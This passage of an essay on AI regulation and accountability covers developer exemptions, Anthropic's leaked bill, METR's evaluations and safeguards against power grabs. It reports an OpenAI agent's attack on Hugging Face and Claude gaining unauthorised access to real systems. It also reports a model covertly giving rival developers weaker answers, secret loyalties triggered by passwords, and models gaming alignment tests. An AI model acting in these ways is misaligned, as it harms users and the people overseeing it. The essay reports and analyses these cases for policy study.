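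The vendor study also suggests a limit to exemptions. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may pick a large one because it fears taking the blame if a small one fails. Exempting the small supplier from safety tests would save it money but might make the hospital more nervous about choosing it.

### Rules that spare small developers

California and the European Union use different criteria to decide which developers their safety rules cover. Under California's SB 53, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

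The EU AI Act's requirements depend mostly on the model rather than the size of the company. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for openly licensed models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights. Training at that scale costs about $14 million, so a well-funded start-up could easily exceed the threshold. The act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, but it does not exempt them.

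California's approach is easier on newcomers, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model before it had significant sales, it would not face California's stricter duties.

An exemption poses a greater risk to public safety as capable models become cheaper to train. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need few enough next year to fall outside SB 53 altogether, and would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. Defenders would have had time to prepare, but the model could still help a criminal in much the same ways. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California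 bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, warning that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also exempts such models.

Cheap models therefore worsen the problems with both kinds of rule. A rule that binds everyone would shut out more of the new developers, and a rule with an exemption would let more of them release dangerous models without testing.

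Governments could avoid some of this by changing who pays for the tests. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example each need $5 million of testing. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would cost the small firm $10,000 and the large one $10 million, which together would cover the same tests for both. The small firm would still lose time, and the large one would object to subsidising a competitor, but this seems better than leaving a dangerous model untested because its developer cannot afford the tests.

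### Whether an AI freeze would lock in the leaders

After the heads of the leading developers backed a joint slowdown in September 2026, the charge that safety rules entrench large developers became much more common. Allyn (2026) reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics feared a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

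Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers from rivals depends on how it works. Suppose a follower is three months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower catches up in three months. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader can charge a premium for longer. A cap on model capability at the leader's present level would eliminate its lead, because the follower could still advance to the cap. The worst case for competition is a cap below the level of what the leader already sells, since the leader could keep selling a model that nobody else could legally build.

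Amodei's proposals include a waiting period for AI that helps to design its successor. Suppose the leading developer triggers a six-month wait in January and a follower triggers one in April. The leader resumes in July and the follower in October, so the three-month gap remains. If the regulator ended both waits in July, the two would resume at the same point. During the wait, the leader would also have revenue from customers to cover its costs, which a newcomer might not have.

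A slowdown therefore need not protect large developers from rivals, but it would be easy to design one that did. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer has called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", according to The Alpena News' *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Such a rule could exempt trailing developers until their models became dangerous, provided the leading companies did not get to choose the capability level at which it applied.

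### The attorneys general's letter and the charge of invented risk

Much of the demand for AI safety rules comes from people who do not own an AI company. The attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked congressional leaders to regulate the industry immediately in a letter dated 23 September 2026. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that the letter centred on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

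The attorneys general wrote that the developers' "incentives make it unlikely that they will act with sufficient speed". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) summarises their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents and international cooperation to pace AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) quotes their demand that the people who make critical safety decisions be "unburdened by profit maximization". In the same letter, the attorneys general asked for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour, so they evidently saw no contradiction between regulating the leading developers and preventing them from shutting out rivals.

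The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against the idea that developers made up the danger of AI-driven hacking. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack, citing an interim report by Hugging Face. They said the agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions, and that Hugging Face had found the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI realised its own technology was responsible. The September letter accused OpenAI of playing the incident down, which a company trying to frighten people into regulation would be unlikely to do. In response to the August letter, OpenAI said it was reviewing the attack with outside advisers, under its board's safety committee, and would publish its findings.

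The incident does not settle whether AI could kill everyone. On that question, the attorneys general quoted Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10 percent within a decade, so their alarm is not wholly independent of the companies. But no reporting so far has revealed internal messages, or similar evidence, showing that executives invented a danger they did not believe in.

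The attorneys general also insisted that Congress leave state AI laws intact. State officials had already urged Congress in 2025 not to put a moratorium on state AI rules into a defence bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). But many separate state laws could be expensive for small firms. If ten states each required their own $500,000 audit, the firm with $10 million in revenue would again be spending half its revenue on audits. A single federal law would be cheaper to obey, but lobbyists would then have only one law to weaken. States could reduce the cost without giving up their powers by accepting one another's audits.

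### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

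Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill was criticized as too weak, although some critics had expected a company to write rules too strict for its rivals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's would let them certify themselves. Some garages that test car emissions have competed for customers by being lenient, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

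Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator, and it would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and barred state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

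*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He promised to narrow the clause on state laws. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

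On 7 December Amodei went further and admitted mistakes. He had not read the text, and he said his team had exceeded its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that he now says federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that Anthropic will support mandatory audits and a waiting period. The bills the company backs in the next few months will be better evidence of its position than the draft or Amodei's admission.

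The draft is fairly good evidence that a large developer tried to shape the law in its own favour, but little evidence that it planned to keep out competitors, because lenient audits and a high bar for blocking models would help a start-up as much as Anthropic. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from a capricious government. That is understandable after the June directive and the Pentagon's blacklisting, but it could still leave the public with weaker rules.

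Large developers also disagree about safety rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If safety rules only served to protect large developers from rivals, those companies would presumably find it easier to agree on them.

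### Weaker answers for rival developers

The critics' best evidence is a rule that Anthropic made on its own. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026, with a 319-page system card describing the model's tests and safeguards. The card disclosed that if Fable detected a request related to frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. For risky requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, Fable openly switched users to a weaker model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

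Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Because very few people build frontier models, that small share could still include many of the requests from Anthropic's potential rivals.

The policy drew angry criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

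Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In its explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. That is a technical advantage, but hiding the safeguard harmed honest users. A researcher who received bad code from Fable might have spent a week looking for a mistake in their own work.

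In its reversal, Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Willison welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely. Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide which lines of research other people may pursue.

Anthropic has a safety argument, since automated AI research could speed up the other dangers that Amodei wants government to test for. But if that research is dangerous, the danger also exists at Anthropic, where Claude already leads a growing share of the work. A limit that applies only to outsiders slows them down while Anthropic continues. Howard's objection therefore still stands after the apology, and a legal waiting period that also bound Anthropic would answer it much better than a notice to users. Until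 there is one, Anthropic could at least let vetted outside researchers use Fable for this work under the same monitoring as its own staff.

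## Can a few powerful developers be held to account?

Anthropic's researchers can use Claude for frontier AI work that its customers are not allowed to do, and outsiders have few ways to check how the researchers use it. Every access limit exempts some insiders in this way. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards against insiders who might use their position to seize power, though they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many plotters may be opportunists who act only when they happen to get an easy chance.

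### Rules for insiders

Davidson and colleagues want developers to log how their own staff use the strongest models and to search the logs for misuse. They also want developers to require several people's permission to run a model without its guardrails (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests), and to put different teams in charge of different stages of development. These rules would make it harder for a chief executive to plan a coup with an unrestricted model or plant a secret loyalty in the next one.

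Suppose a chief executive needs permission from two colleagues, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 1 percent. But the chief executive can often choose who holds those jobs, and can replace people until he finds two who agree. The security staff who enforce the rules also work for him, though he is the person they most need to restrain.

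The logs matter because planning a coup can look like lobbying until someone reads many sessions together. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, is a harder problem. Technical staff do it routinely in their research, and it can produce a model that no longer follows its original rules. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution.

Developers can at least detect tampering with a finished model. When training ends, they can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several safe places. If anyone changes the weights later, they will no longer match the fingerprint. This check cannot detect a loyalty that somebody added during training.

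### Audits for secret loyalties

To find a loyalty added during training, an auditor has to investigate how the developer made the model. Davidson and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internals, the training data, the code and the record of who changed it. They prefer independent auditors, but if a company refuses to give them full access, its own staff could do the more in-depth parts of the audit.

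An experiment at Anthropic supports giving auditors access to a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams had that access, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed.

Suppose a model acts on a secret loyalty in response to only one in a million of the prompts an auditor might try. An auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 10 percent chance of seeing this at least once. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take three million prompts. If the trigger is a password, no realistic number of prompts will be enough.

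Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which seems to include secret loyalties, is low. The claim takes up less than a page, compared with about nine pages on whether the models have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic may well be right, but an outsider would want much more evidence before trusting its models with weapons.

Audits could also fail because the auditors fall behind. If one project is far ahead, only its own staff may understand the newest ways of hiding a loyalty in an AI system, and the AI systems used in the audit might share that loyalty.

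### Sharing the strongest models

Giving several institutions access to the same models would stop one person from having abilities nobody else can match. Davidson and colleagues would vary the recipients with the ability:

- Employees and auditors would get models that are good at AI research, so that nobody could plant a loyalty that others were unable to detect.
- People who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first, with several parties watching how they used them.
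- Most abilities in political strategy would go to the public. If that were too dangerous, they would still go to all political parties and some foreign governments.
- Military abilities would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee their development and use.

The developer would have to provide this access, and if it was unwilling, a contract or law would have to require it. But equal access to a model would not give everyone equal power. A president who could run a million copies would badly outmatch a legislature that could run a thousand, so an agreement to share models should also cover compute. Each extra recipient also adds a place from which a model could leak.

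### Government oversight and independent suppliers

Davidson and colleagues rely on government oversight mainly to stop a company from secretly building weapons. They want the executive and the legislature each to have technical experts. They also want developers to share information with several legislators from every major party, because a president can dismiss the head of an agency but not an opposition senator. Finally, they want legal protection for whistleblowers, in case official reports leave something out.

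Officials may not understand what a developer shows them, or may never see the important part. The Hugging Face attack, for example, fell below California's reporting threshold. Oversight by the executive branch alone also offers no protection against a plot by the president.

A defence ministry could guard against a supplier's secret loyalties by using AI from several independent developers to design and check its weapons. It would also avoid depending on one system with one set of flaws. But if an army got its robots in equal shares from five suppliers, a disloyal supplier would control a fifth of them. That could be enough for a coup if the other robots did nothing, so they would need orders and the means to intervene.

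Davidson and colleagues propose ways to restrain a president whose robots would otherwise all obey him. His orders could pass through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Generals will object that this slows an army down in a war. The delay seems acceptable for orders to deploy robots at home, where a coup would take place and speed matters less.

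### AI that refuses

Developers can also train an AI to refuse to help with a power grab. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. Helping to seize extreme, illegitimate control over society is among the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

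In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec lists human agency as one of five values. It says models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest guide to what they value.

But whoever trains a model can train it to stop refusing. Anthropic leaves this possible on purpose, and with good reason, because a model that had acquired bad values and fought every attempt to change them would be dangerous. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not resist correction or retraining through the company's proper channels. Claude should stop helping if someone at Anthropic tries to retrain it without authorisation, but it has no such instruction if the company's leaders approve the retraining through the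 usual process.

The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Developers routinely run models with fewer safeguards internally, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard for cybersecurity tests. A plotter might therefore find that the company already has a suitable model.

Davidson and colleagues want AI to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. Anthropic tells Claude not to make unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough. The two positions are compatible if a developer authorises a reporting channel in advance, for example to its board and an outside auditor.

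Training AI to refuse to help with a plot makes the plot harder to carry out, even if a chief executive can retrain the model. Retraining takes compute, time and probably some help, all of which leave traces. Whether anyone notices those traces depends on logs and audits, so training AI to refuse is much more useful in a company that other people can inspect.

### What outside evaluators have found

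Preparing for outside inspection helped Anthropic find a case of unauthorised access that it had missed. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

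Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours each working day would need almost 13 years to read those 9.2 million. Evaluators therefore have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and they should use another developer's model for at least some of it.

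METR had been examining developers for some time with less access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might go rogue. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also run a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

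On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had begun receiving employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

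Five days later METR published a review it had written under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

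The reviewers could not confirm that the models were free of dangerous misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review offers only limited reassurance, because that reassurance weakens with each more capable model.

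Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. It suggested small changes, and METR says these did not change any of its conclusions.

METR saw much more private data for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Because the company sets these thresholds itself, an evaluator who finds that a model may have crossed one cannot stop the company from changing it.

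The public learned less from the other November report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since rivals do copy one another's methods, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. METR also says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That right is much broader than the categories announced in October, so the terms for later work are worth watching.

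In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that talk of auditing was premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. An accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, whereas METR has to work out the rules as it goes along. Other researchers will find it much harder to improve those rules if they cannot see the evidence.

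### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares offices with a few of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. The philanthropic organisation that funded METR's parent group gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. That organisation's former head now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

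An auditing firm with ties like these would probably have to turn the job down. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But METR's October review showed little sign of favouritism, and most people with the necessary skills have some connection to the industry. The best solution would be for somebody other than the developers to choose evaluators and pay them, perhaps from a levy on the whole industry.

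Anthropic gave up its veto a month after Gyges wrote, so that part of the arrangement has improved. His objection about authority still stands, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter, which was addressed to several of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

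OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared.

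Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

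Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company that opens its files to evaluators still needs rules about what staff may disclose, and well-meaning staff can break them. But OpenAI has offered no public evidence that these three broke its rules. An independent member of its board could review the investigation and publish a summary without revealing secrets.

The dismissals could make evaluation harder whichever account is true. The researchers worried that the way OpenAI communicated about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say will probably tell METR less than the rules permit, and METR may never find out what it missed. Developers could reduce this danger by agreeing in writing with evaluators beforehand that staff may answer any question and that the evaluator is responsible for keeping the answer confidential.

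### What a bank supervisor can do

Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The daily work looks similar, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. American supervisors can demand any record, and their agencies can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice.

Bank regulators can limit a bank's growth. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. A similar power over AI would let a regulator stop a developer from training a more capable model until it had fixed the faults that evaluators found. METR, an independent evaluator, can only publish its findings and hope that customers, employees or politicians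 respond.

Supervisors with legal powers do not always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, partly to avoid causing bank runs. METR has an advantage over them because it is free to publish, and an AI supervisor should have both that freedom and legal powers.

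### Government control

A government could go beyond supervision and take over the leading developers. That would only transfer exclusive access from the chief executives to officials who also command an army. It would also weaken some safeguards, because the government would be supervising itself and secrecy laws could keep employees from talking to outsiders.

If a government does centralise AI development, Davidson and colleagues prefer a public-private partnership to full nationalisation. They would let several organisations sell access to the project's models, and have legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project. As an example of shared authority, they mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent.

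That agreement also shows how easily such authority can disappear. Britain did consent before the bombing of Japan. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of it when they passed a law in 1946 that ended most nuclear cooperation. Britain gave up its veto in 1948. An agreement to share control of AI would be more likely to last if legislatures voted for it and the public knew its terms.

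### Four things that can be shared separately

People who want to spread power over AI more widely may mean the ability to build it, access to it, authority over it or the income from it, and each of these can be shared without the others.

Open weights and published methods spread the ability to build AI, but they don't give anyone a say in what the largest developers do.

Access is already the most widely shared of the four. More than a billion people use AI models, nearly all on terms that a company sets and can change. METR's six researchers have far better access than any customer but no more authority over Anthropic's decisions.

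Authority over an AI model can be spread widely even when few people can use it. Suppose only one secure laboratory may run a model that can design pathogens. A panel of scientists, judges, legislators and allied governments could still decide who works there, what they may do and when to shut the model down. Fear of misuse justifies limiting how many people can use such a model, but not letting one company or one president make all the decisions about it.

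Sharing income does the least to change who is in charge. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000 each, from a fund built on oil revenue, but the dividend gives them no vote on where companies drill. An AI dividend would start much smaller. A 5 percent levy on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 would have provided about $4.40 for each American. The dividend could become very important if AI took over most paid work, but so would the authority to stop the payments.
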